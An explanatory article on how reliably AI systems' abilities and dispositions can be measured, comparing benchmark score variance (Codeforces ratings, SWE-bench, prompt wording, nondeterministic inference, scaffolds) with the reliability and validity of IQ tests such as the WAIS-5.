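# How reliably can the properties of AI systems be measured, and is such testing as meaningful as human intelligence testing?

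## What does it mean for a test score to be reliable?

AI evaluation is the practice of giving artificial intelligence systems standard tasks and scoring the results. Developers publish the scores to compare their products, and governments use them to judge risks. As with an IQ test, somebody has to show that the score would be much the same on another day and that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have worked on these problems for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

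Most AI systems tested today rely on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The text a user gives the model is the prompt. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and deciding for itself what to do next.

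Testers examine AI systems for several kinds of property. Abilities are what a system can do, such as solving equations. Dispositions are what it tends to do, such as giving way to a user who is wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), separates tests of "propensity" from tests of capability for this reason. Efficiency is how much a system achieves for the money, computing time or practice it uses.

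### Two models change places

Codeforces runs online programming contests and rates competitors on the Elo scale, also used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one competitor will beat the other. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, put five models through the same eight Codeforces contests three times. In the first run MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 points and DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1,365. In the third run MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,483 and DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1,580. Taken at face value, the first run gives MiniMax-M2 a 94% chance of beating DeepSeek v3.1, and the third gives it 36%.

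The same models, given the same problems, had solved different ones on different runs. A single problem can greatly affect a score. In one hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, a difference of 1,348 points, which is enough to change an eight-contest average by almost 170.

This is an extreme case. Kimi K2, another of the five models, stayed between 1,919 and 1,948 throughout. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The noisier benchmarks tended to be small, with 100 or 180 questions. When reruns do change a ranking, they tend to swap models that are close together. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten repetitions of a ranking by an AI judge (a model that grades other models' outputs). The same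 model came top every time, while one pair in the middle of the table swapped places in four of the ten. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on a coding leaderboard were too close to separate.

### Three questions about one score

Someone who hears about the Codeforces result may well conclude that the test is unreliable, or that the models are. These are different complaints, and people often confuse both with a third.

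A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when someone repeats it on the same thing. MiniMax-M2's rating was not very reliable in this sense.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. The interpretation usually involves a construct, an unobserved property that the test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning ability or extraversion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the typical example of developers who claim "mathematical reasoning" for a system when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. That accuracy may be good evidence of reasoning, but the developers need to show that it is. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) describes how to support such a claim for a model that does well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The evidence would have to show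 that olympiad problems call on all the components of reasoning and nothing else, and that a model that excels at them can also solve textbook linear algebra problems in another format. Since validity belongs to an interpretation or use, the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A Codeforces rating might be a good predictor of results in the next contest but a poor basis for choosing a model to maintain a bank's software.

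Operational reliability, as engineers use the term, is how dependably a system does its job across repeated runs and changed conditions. It is a property of the system, whereas measurement reliability is a property of the scores, so an unreliable system can have highly reliable scores. Suppose that an agent completes a booking task in 60% of attempts. Repeated tests of a thousand attempts each will nearly always give a figure within about three points of 60%, so the measurement is highly repeatable even though the agent fails four customers in ten.

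They can also be hard to separate, as they were in the Codeforces ratings. If a model solves a problem on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, the inconsistency is noise to a tester who wants to know its general level of skill, but it is the main finding for a customer who needs the problem solved on Tuesday.

Published documents do not keep these senses separate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its widely used risk management framework, uses both reliability and validation in the engineering sense. It defines reliability as an item's ability to do what is required of it, without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions, and validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST (2025), which reports on a pilot evaluation of AI applications, defined validity itself as the degree to which an application's output met those requirements.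 A travel-planning chatbot could therefore be called "valid" under this definition, which would make no sense in a psychologist's vocabulary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also uses the engineering sense, dividing the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

But NIST does not stick to one usage. Its discussion of mathematical reasoning uses "construct validity" as a psychologist would, and the abstract of its 2026 report on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3, refers to "reliable AI benchmarking", where "reliable" must describe the measurements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "reliability" both for a model's dependable performance and for the quality of grades from AI judges. The vocabulary may yet settle. NIST is revising its framework, and it invited comments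 on how to define the basic terms of AI testing with its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). In the meantime, a reader told that a system "passed reliability testing" needs to find out whether "reliability" refers to the system's performance or to the measurements.

### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory turns measurement reliability into a number. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, note that historians often trace the theory to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman on how measurement error weakens correlations. It starts from a thought experiment. Imagine that a test-taker could sit equivalent versions of a test endlessly, without learning or tiring. The average of all those scores is the true score, T. The score on any one occasion, X, differs from it by some error, E:

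X = T + E

A test-taker's "true score", T, is the long-run average of the scores this procedure gives them. The error averages zero because the theory defines T this way. T is not the test-taker's real amount of intelligence or coding skill, though the name leads many people to think it is.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a repetition. It could be the same items again, new items of the same kind, or the same answers with a new grader. Lee and Harris stress that no choice is right for every purpose. The choice changes the correct margin of error. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* uses 495 results per model, from five runs on each of 99 programming problems. A common shortcut treats all 495 as independent, which gives a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as it should be for predicting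 a rerun on the same 99 problems.

Now take a whole group of test-takers. Their observed scores vary partly because their true scores differ and partly because of error. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances (a variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD) simply add:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability, as a coefficient, is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between test-takers:

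reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. It also equals the correlation between two equivalent sittings of the test, because the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and the two sets of scores share only the true score, T. Researchers can't observe reliability directly, but they can estimate it from this correlation.

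### From a coefficient to a margin of error

A coefficient of 0.90 is hard to apply to a particular score. The standard error of measurement is easier to use, because it gives the typical distance between an observed score and the true score in score points. It follows from the two equations above. The error variance is what remains of the observed variance after the true-score share has gone:

Var(E) = Var(X) − Var(T) = Var(X) × (1 − reliability)

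Taking the square root of both sides gives

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

On an IQ scale with an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a person whose true score is 100 will score between about 95 and 105 on 95% of occasions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, applies the same calculation to a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90 on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error is 5 × √0.10, or about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval around one model's score extends about 3.2 points either way. Models within about three points of each other may therefore swap ranks when someone repeats the test. On many leaderboards, dozens of models are that close.

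The margin of error for comparing two models is wider than the margin for one, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.58 × √2, or about 2.2 points. Two models whose true scores are one point apart will be ranked in the wrong order about one time in three, and two models three points apart about one time in eleven. The gap between measured scores must be about 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

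The IQ test has the larger standard error here, even though it is more reliable, because its scores are spread over more points. Its standard error of 2.6 points is about a sixth of an SD, while the benchmark's 1.6 points is nearly a third of one. Lee and Harris warn against comparing standard errors across different scales.

A weakness of the coefficient is that it depends on who takes the test. Suppose a buyer looks only at the strongest models on the benchmark, and their scores have an SD of 2 points instead of 5. The error variance is still 2.5 (the square of 1.58), but the observed variance is now only 4, so the reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.38. The test is no worse than before and still separates strong models from weak ones well. But a buyer choosing among the leaders only needs it to separate strong models from one another, which it does badly.

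The amount of error also varies within a group. The standard error of measurement is a kind of average, and Lee and Harris argue that testers pay too little attention to how error varies between test-takers and score levels. In the Codeforces runs, Kimi K2's score varied by 29 points and MiniMax-M2's by 349. A margin of error averaged across the two would be far too wide for Kimi K2 and far too narrow for MiniMax-M2.

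### Repeatable and wrong

In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has perfect measurement reliability. A patient whose temperature is 37 degrees gets a reading of 39 every time. In classical test theory, the patient's true score is 39 and the error is zero, because the theory deals only with random error, which varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next and averages out over many of them. The extra two degrees are systematic error, which recurs in every measurement, so the average of a hundred readings would still be 39.

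High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a thermometer is always off by two degrees, its readings are consistent but are not valid evidence of a fever. They can still show which of two patients is hotter, because the error is the same for both.

A score must still be reliable to be valid. If a thermometer's readings vary randomly by several degrees, a single reading is a poor guide to the patient's temperature, even if the readings are right on average. Spearman's work on correlations shows that, as long as the errors are random, a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore correlate at most 0.70 with any other measure, however well its questions were chosen, and a test with a reliability of zero predicts nothing.

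Systematic errors in AI testing are seldom as harmless as a constant offset, because they affect some systems more than others. Codeforces deducts points for failed submissions that come before a successful one, so when a model has made several attempts at a problem, its score can depend on which one the tester submits first. Zheng and colleagues found that submitting the same solutions in a different order could change a rating in a single contest by as much as 236 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 394 for Qwen3 235b. Rerunning the test will not reveal this error if the tester always submits the failures first.

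An error of this kind can even raise the reliability coefficient. A likely cause is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, since a model that has memorised the answers will usually keep getting them right. The earlier benchmark, with a reliability of 0.90, had a true-score variance of 22.5 and an error variance of 2.5. Suppose that some models have memorised more of the items than others, and that this adds 10 to the variance of the scores, unrelated to skill. Because the advantage recurs on every repetition, it counts as true-score variance, and the reliability rises to 32.5 / 35, or 0.93, even though the scores are now a worse guide to skill.

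Repeating a measurement in exactly the same way will never expose a systematic error, but deliberately changing the procedure sometimes will. For example, some AI judges favour whichever of two answers they see first. Such a judge can pick the same answer every time it sees the pair in the same order, then pick the other answer when the tester reverses the order.

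## How reliable and how meaningful are human intelligence tests?

Intelligence tests are a natural standard of comparison for AI testing because they have been researched for so long. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe the scales of the American psychologist David Wechsler as the most popular IQ tests in the world for more than half a century. The fifth edition of the adult test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), came out in August 2024.

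### How psychologists build an IQ test

An examiner gives the WAIS-5 to one person at a time. The test has 20 subtests, each with its own type of item, and seven of them produce the main score, the full-scale IQ. These seven include explaining words, copying patterns with blocks, and repeating a string of digits in numerical order. They take about 45 minutes in total, according to *WAIS-5 by the numbers*, a summary from the test's publisher, Pearson.

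Test writers draft more items than they need and try them out. A good item discriminates, meaning that people who do well on the rest of the test get it right more often than people who do badly. When researchers adapted the children's Wechsler test for Indonesia, weaker children did better than stronger ones on several hard items. The likely cause, according to *The Adaptation of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, was guessing. The multiple-choice puzzles had no "don't know" option, and the researchers gave every child every item, whereas examiners normally stop after a run of failures.

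Next comes the scale. Between February 2023 and January 2024 the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, a sample that closely matched the 2022 census in sex, ethnicity, education and region. Their results supply the norms, the tables that turn a count of right answers into an IQ. The norms compare each person with others of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (number of SDs above or below the average for that age)

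By convention, IQ scores are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone one standard deviation above average therefore gets 115 and outscores about 84% of their age group. Because an IQ is a position within a population, a person with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

Age norms also hide some large differences. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) put all adult age groups on the same scale. By the mid-sixties, average processing speed was more than one standard deviation below its level at ages 20 to 24, but a 67-year-old with average speed for that age still scores 100.

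The norms apply only if everyone takes the test the same way, so examiners follow fixed instructions, time limits and scoring rules.

### How repeatable are the scores?

The full-scale IQ on the WAIS-5 has an average reliability of 0.97. Figures like this come mostly from internal consistency, the degree to which the parts of a test agree with one another in a single sitting. They cannot reflect the effect of a bad night's sleep, which lowers scores on all the parts together. To measure such effects, the publisher tested 201 people twice, 29 days apart on average, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93.

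Using a reliability of 0.93 instead of 0.97 raises the standard error of measurement from 2.6 points to 4.0 and widens the 95% interval from about five points either way to about eight. A school that wants to know what a student would score next month should use the wider interval.

Another 186 people took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, about four weeks apart. Their scores correlated at 0.92, almost as highly as two sittings of the same edition. A person's result seems to depend little on which edition they take, although the two tests are similar because Pearson kept 15 of the 20 subtests from the old one.

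Scores on parts of the test are less reliable than the full-scale score. The WAIS-5 gives five index scores, for abilities such as working memory and processing speed, with reliabilities from 0.90 to 0.97. In the Indonesian pilot, 11 of 13 subtests had reliabilities above 0.80, and the weakest estimates were between 0.73 and 0.79. The full-scale score is more reliable because errors on its seven subtests partly cancel out. The lower reliability of the part scores is a reason for caution about profiles of strengths and weaknesses. If two indexes each have a reliability of 0.90, the difference between them has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a person's working memory score must be about 13 points below their verbal score for the difference to be statistically significant.

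A retest correlation does not detect a gain that everyone shares. If everybody gained exactly five points on the second sitting, the correlation would be the same as if nobody had gained any. People tend to gain a few IQ points when they repeat a test within weeks, usually more on puzzles and speeded tasks than on vocabulary. Psychologists call this a practice effect. In the comparison of the two WAIS editions, some people took the old test first and others the new one, so that practice would not favour either edition. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman still list practice effects among the study's limitations.

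People's abilities can change over the years, so a falling correlation between their scores does not necessarily mean the test is bad. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that tested a total of 87,408 people more than once. Rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times, averaged 0.76 across all abilities and 0.80 for general intelligence in 20-year-olds retested after five years. Most of the decline in this correlation comes in the first five years or so. Children's scores at age 11 in the Scottish Mental Surveys correlated at 0.67 with scores 59 years later and at 0.54 with scores 79 years later.

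These figures are high for psychology, but an individual's score can still change considerably. If a 20-year-old has an IQ of 115 and the correlation is 0.80, the best guess for their IQ at 25 is 112, with a 95% range of about 94 to 130. Part of that spread is measurement error, and part can come from changing the test. Breit and colleagues found that the stability of general intelligence was about 0.10 lower when researchers used different tests on the two occasions.

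### Why do unlike tests agree?

People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at copying block patterns, although the tasks seem to have little in common. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. In 1904 Spearman proposed that every such test draws, to a greater or lesser degree, on one common factor, general intelligence or *g*. Researchers estimate a loading for each test, which is its correlation with the common factor. If *g* is the only thing two tests share, then

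correlation between tests A and B = loading of A × loading of B

If *g* alone explained why tests correlate, two tests with *g* loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. Some pairs correlate more strongly than this because they have more in common than *g*, as two verbal tests do. Psychologists therefore moved to hierarchical models, with *g* at the top and more specific abilities below. The current standard, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, has 17 broad abilities, six of them still tentative.

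Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a cause, perhaps a general efficiency of the brain that improves performance on every test. Others think it only summarises the correlations between tests, as a price index summarises prices without causing them. The same correlations would appear if each test drew on many separate mental processes, some of them shared with other tests. They would also appear if improving one ability improved others during childhood, as when reading builds knowledge and knowledge makes reading easier. Since all these accounts predict the correlations, the correlations cannot show which is right. In their study of ageing, Winter and colleagues report that prominent theorists often disagree about whether *g* is worth measuring at all.

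An employer who only wants to predict job performance can ignore this dispute, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims to have raised intelligence. If *g* is a summary of test scores, a course that teaches vocabulary can raise the full-scale score without improving anything else.

### What do the scores predict?

*g* is of practical interest mainly because the scores predict outcomes outside the testing room. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* describes their relationship with academic and job performance as consistent. Training results are among the better-predicted outcomes. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, cite a correlation of 0.55 across ten US Navy training schools with 26,097 students, and one of 0.44 between a military entrance test and final grades for 224,048 people.

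Estimates of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance have fallen a great deal. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51, in a summary cited more than 6,500 times. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, each correlation can be converted into the chance that the higher scorer of two people is also the better performer.

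| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies since 2000, corrected | 0.22 | 57% |
| Studies since 2000, uncorrected | 0.16 | 55% |

Nobody objects to correcting for the unreliability of the performance measure, which is usually a supervisor's rating. The quarrel is over range restriction. Researchers can only observe the performance of people who got the job, and those people may have more similar test scores than the applicants did. A narrower spread lowers the correlation, just as a benchmark's reliability falls when a buyer looks only at the leading models. To undo this, researchers use the ratio U, the SD among applicants divided by the SD among employees:

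corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Hunter had estimated that the spread of employees' scores was 0.67 times that of the working population, so U was about 1.5. With that value, the formula raises 0.31 to 0.44. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was also only for jobs of medium complexity, so the two headline figures cover slightly different jobs.

Sackett and colleagues argue that such a large correction seldom makes sense. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the SD of test scores among those hired is 0.60 of the SD among all applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whom the firm had probably chosen in some other way, such as by interview. If interview ratings correlate at 0.50 with test scores, which is about the highest correlation they could find between two different selection methods, the SD among those hired is still at least 0.90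 of the SD among all applicants, unless the firm hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues therefore left the correction out.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Hunter based his figure of 0.67 on data. Most of the evidence concerns one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery of the US Employment Service, and its manual lists the standard deviation for every sample. Employees can also become more alike even when no test is used to select them, because weak performers leave and strong ones get promoted. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that missing information about applicants is not evidence that their scores had the same spread as employees' scores. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply from Sackett's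 side, accepts the correction wherever the necessary information exists, but maintains that that information is usually missing and that severe restriction is uncommon.

The corrected correlation depends on the comparison group. An employer chooses among the applicants for one job, who are more alike than the whole workforce, but perhaps not by much. Both sets of critics cite an earlier finding by Sackett and a co-author that applicants' SDs are only about 10% smaller on average. Reducing Hunter's workforce SD by 10% gives a corrected correlation of about 0.40, roughly midway between the rival figures. The lower result for this century's studies is harder to attribute to a missing correction, since even the uncorrected figure is only 0.16. Ones and Viswesvaran, who had seen an earlier version of that analysis, suspect that recent studies over-represent findings unfavourable to the tests.

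Cucina and Hayes focus on supervisors' ratings. In one set of older studies, test scores correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Neither figure was corrected for range restriction, so the difference does not depend on the disputed statistics. It suggests that intelligence tests are better at predicting whether people can do the work than how highly their bosses will rate them. Several of the critics continued the argument together in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

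Even on the lower estimates, intelligence tests have some value, but they are no longer the best predictors of job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for job knowledge tests, so measures close to the job do better on average than measures of general traits. Cucina and Hayes reply that job knowledge tests correlate at 0.50 with intelligence tests, so an employer who uses a job knowledge test is partly testing intelligence. The correlation for intelligence tests also varies considerably between settings, and Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that it is below 0.13 in about one setting in ten.

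### What gives an IQ score its meaning?

The meaning of an IQ score depends on a defined population, norms, individuals who stay much the same over time, test items that are kept secret, and evidence that scores predict outcomes. Weakness in any of these limits what we can infer from the score.

The population of the WAIS-5 is people aged 16 to 90 living in the United States. A vocabulary item can be much harder in one language than in another, so a translated test needs new trials and a new sample, as in Indonesia. Pearson produces a separate edition even for Canada. Someone outside the population can still take the test and get a score, but the score doesn't show where they stand among their peers.

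Test norms go out of date. In the United States, average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for most of the past century, a trend called the Flynn effect. People who take an old test therefore score higher than they would against current norms. Proposed explanations for the rise include better schooling, better nutrition and greater familiarity with tests. It is unclear whether the rise reflects greater ability. It may be partly due to a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores regardless of group or generation.

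The correction can be a matter of life and death, because in 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The usual guideline is to subtract 0.3 points for each year since the publisher collected the norms. Suppose that a prisoner scored 73 on the WAIS-IV in 2024, when its norms were about 16 years old. The guideline lowers the score to about 68, below the traditional cut-off of 70. But Winter and colleagues found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade between the last two editions, and at that rate the corrected score is 71. (Diagnosis also takes account of measurement error and everyday functioning, so neither figure would decide the case alone.)

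An intelligence test score is useful for long-term decisions only if the person would score about the same later. Breit and colleagues take a correlation of 0.80 between scores from two test sessions as the minimum for decisions about individuals. Adults' scores meet this standard even when the sessions are more than five years apart, but children's scores meet it only after about age seven, and then only over short intervals. A four-year-old's score may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a school, even if it accurately measures the child's performance that week.

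Publishers restrict access to intelligence test materials because someone who has practiced the actual puzzles can answer them without the reasoning they normally require, which raises the score without improving the ability. Pearson, for example, sells the WAIS-5 only to suitably trained professionals, under its "Qualification level C" label. General coaching in test-taking also raises scores without improving ability, though the problem is milder.

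Evidence that a test predicts an outcome, like validity in general, is specific to a use. A manager who hires clerks by their full-scale IQ needs evidence that it predicts how well clerks do their job, rather than a correlation with grades at a Navy training school.

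## Why does an AI system score differently when it is tested again?

People who retake an IQ test have had some practice, and they may be more tired or in a worse mood than the first time. Psychologists cannot separate these influences from chance by testing one person repeatedly, because each sitting adds practice.

Models do not have this problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a model can give independent answers to the same question as often as a tester likes. The tester can restore the model to exactly the same state, run many copies side by side and ask one question a thousand times, and no copy will remember the others. Practice and mood drop out. (Agents can leave notes or files behind, so the tester has to clear these away. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs,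 Different Results*, ran every trial of their coding agents in a fresh copy of the working environment.)

A test of an AI system measures a combination of a model, its settings, a prompt, a server and often a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Any of these can differ between two tests reported under the same model name, and the score can change as a result.

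### Random choice of words

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The model then continues from the text that includes the new token, so a chance difference early on can lead to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

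An AI system's score on a single task can change greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted the same 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. Its overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out, as errors on the subtests of an IQ test do.

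The average score varies less between runs when a benchmark has more tasks and when fewer of them are ones the system sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Bjarnason and his co-authors ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Each agent's best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points if the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task. The real figure is lower because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others, and those tasks add little or no variation.

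When a test has only one task, random differences between runs can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that a dependable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

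Some models are also more variable than others. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines. Over ten runs at a low temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave almost identical predictions from run to run, with coefficients of at least 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's coefficient was only 0.60 on one of the questions.

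### Why temperature zero does not settle it

The same prompt often produces different text when it is run again, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces these differences to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a program starts with a 1 followed by 20 zeros, adds 0.1 and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0. If it subtracts the large number before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Running a language model involves an enormous number of additions. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that this was the main cause of the variation, although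 many engineers had blamed chance differences in which of a chip's parallel processors finished first. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a model's answer can change with the number of requests other users send at the same time.

These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

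Testers who run a model on their own machines can choose to accept that trade-off, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider. For agents, lowering the temperature may not make scores more repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. With one scaffold, lowering the temperature to zero also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

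A perfectly repeatable answer can mislead too. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small models make each judgement in a set 100 times. At temperature zero the verdicts never changed, which gave a reliability coefficient of exactly 1. At a temperature of 0.25 the coefficients ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing the randomness had hidden the uncertainty, because the repeated verdict was still only one of several the model might have given.

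### Wording and format

Rewording a question can change whether an AI model answers it correctly. This is less of a problem with people, since someone who can add up the thickness of four books can usually do so whether the question is curt or polite. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and generated an average of 20 rewordings per problem that were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 93.4% on school mathematics problems in their original wording. It answered 38.2% of the problems correctly in every wording and 99.2% correctly in at least one.

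The 38.2% figure counts a problem as failed if Phi-4 gets any wording of it wrong, so it is not Phi-4's score on a typical rewording of the test. A model that randomly got 4% of rewordings wrong would fail at least one out of 20 on more than half the problems. Another language model, not a person, checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, and even a few faulty rewordings would lower this worst-case figure.

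Average scores usually change much less. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four prompts on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. But *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

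An AI system's score can change partly because of how its answers are scored. Many scoring programs look for the answer in a fixed form or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, so they can miss a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Gemma-2 a science quiz using 12 prompt templates. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point.

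The models' answers still depend on wording. When people checked a sample of the answers by hand, 27% of the questions had answers that were right under some templates and wrong under others. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, as chance successes and failures do between runs. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will answer a particular question correctly when a user phrases it differently.

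If a change of wording lowers every model's score by the same number of points, their ranking stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions changed the accuracy of most models but largely preserved their order. However, a change to the prompt cannot be relied on to affect every model equally. Huang and Lee moved party affiliation from the end of each respondent's profile to the beginning. On one of the two vaccine questions, this clearly brought the predictions of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to the real answers but made no detectable difference to Gemini 3 Flash's.

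### The choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points as an estimate of how it would do on similar problems. Two models tested on separate sets of this size would have to score 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

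Rerunning the same 164 problems does not reduce this error, but testing both models on the same problems helps, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The difference needed to tell them apart then falls to about 8 points, and to between 2 and 4 if the tester also averages over many answers to each problem.

Researchers can therefore disagree about which source of variation is largest. Messing attributes about 80% of the uncertainty in an average MMLU score to the choice of questions. Wang finds that random variation in the answers usually matters more, but Wang compares two models on the same questions, which cancels much of the variation due to the choice of questions.

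### Scaffolds, settings and silent updates

Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than any of the random variation described above. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a model designed for coding agents, and DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with a scaffold called R2E-Gym, on SWE-bench Verified. With a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview (63.5% against 31.4%). With R2E-Gym, which is more elaborate, the two models solved about the same number (34.9% and 34.4%).

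An agent's effect on the score depends on the model it uses, so no fixed correction would remove it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that switching to a larger model helped one of their agents more than twice as much as the other two. They conclude that testers should evaluate each agent and model as a pair.

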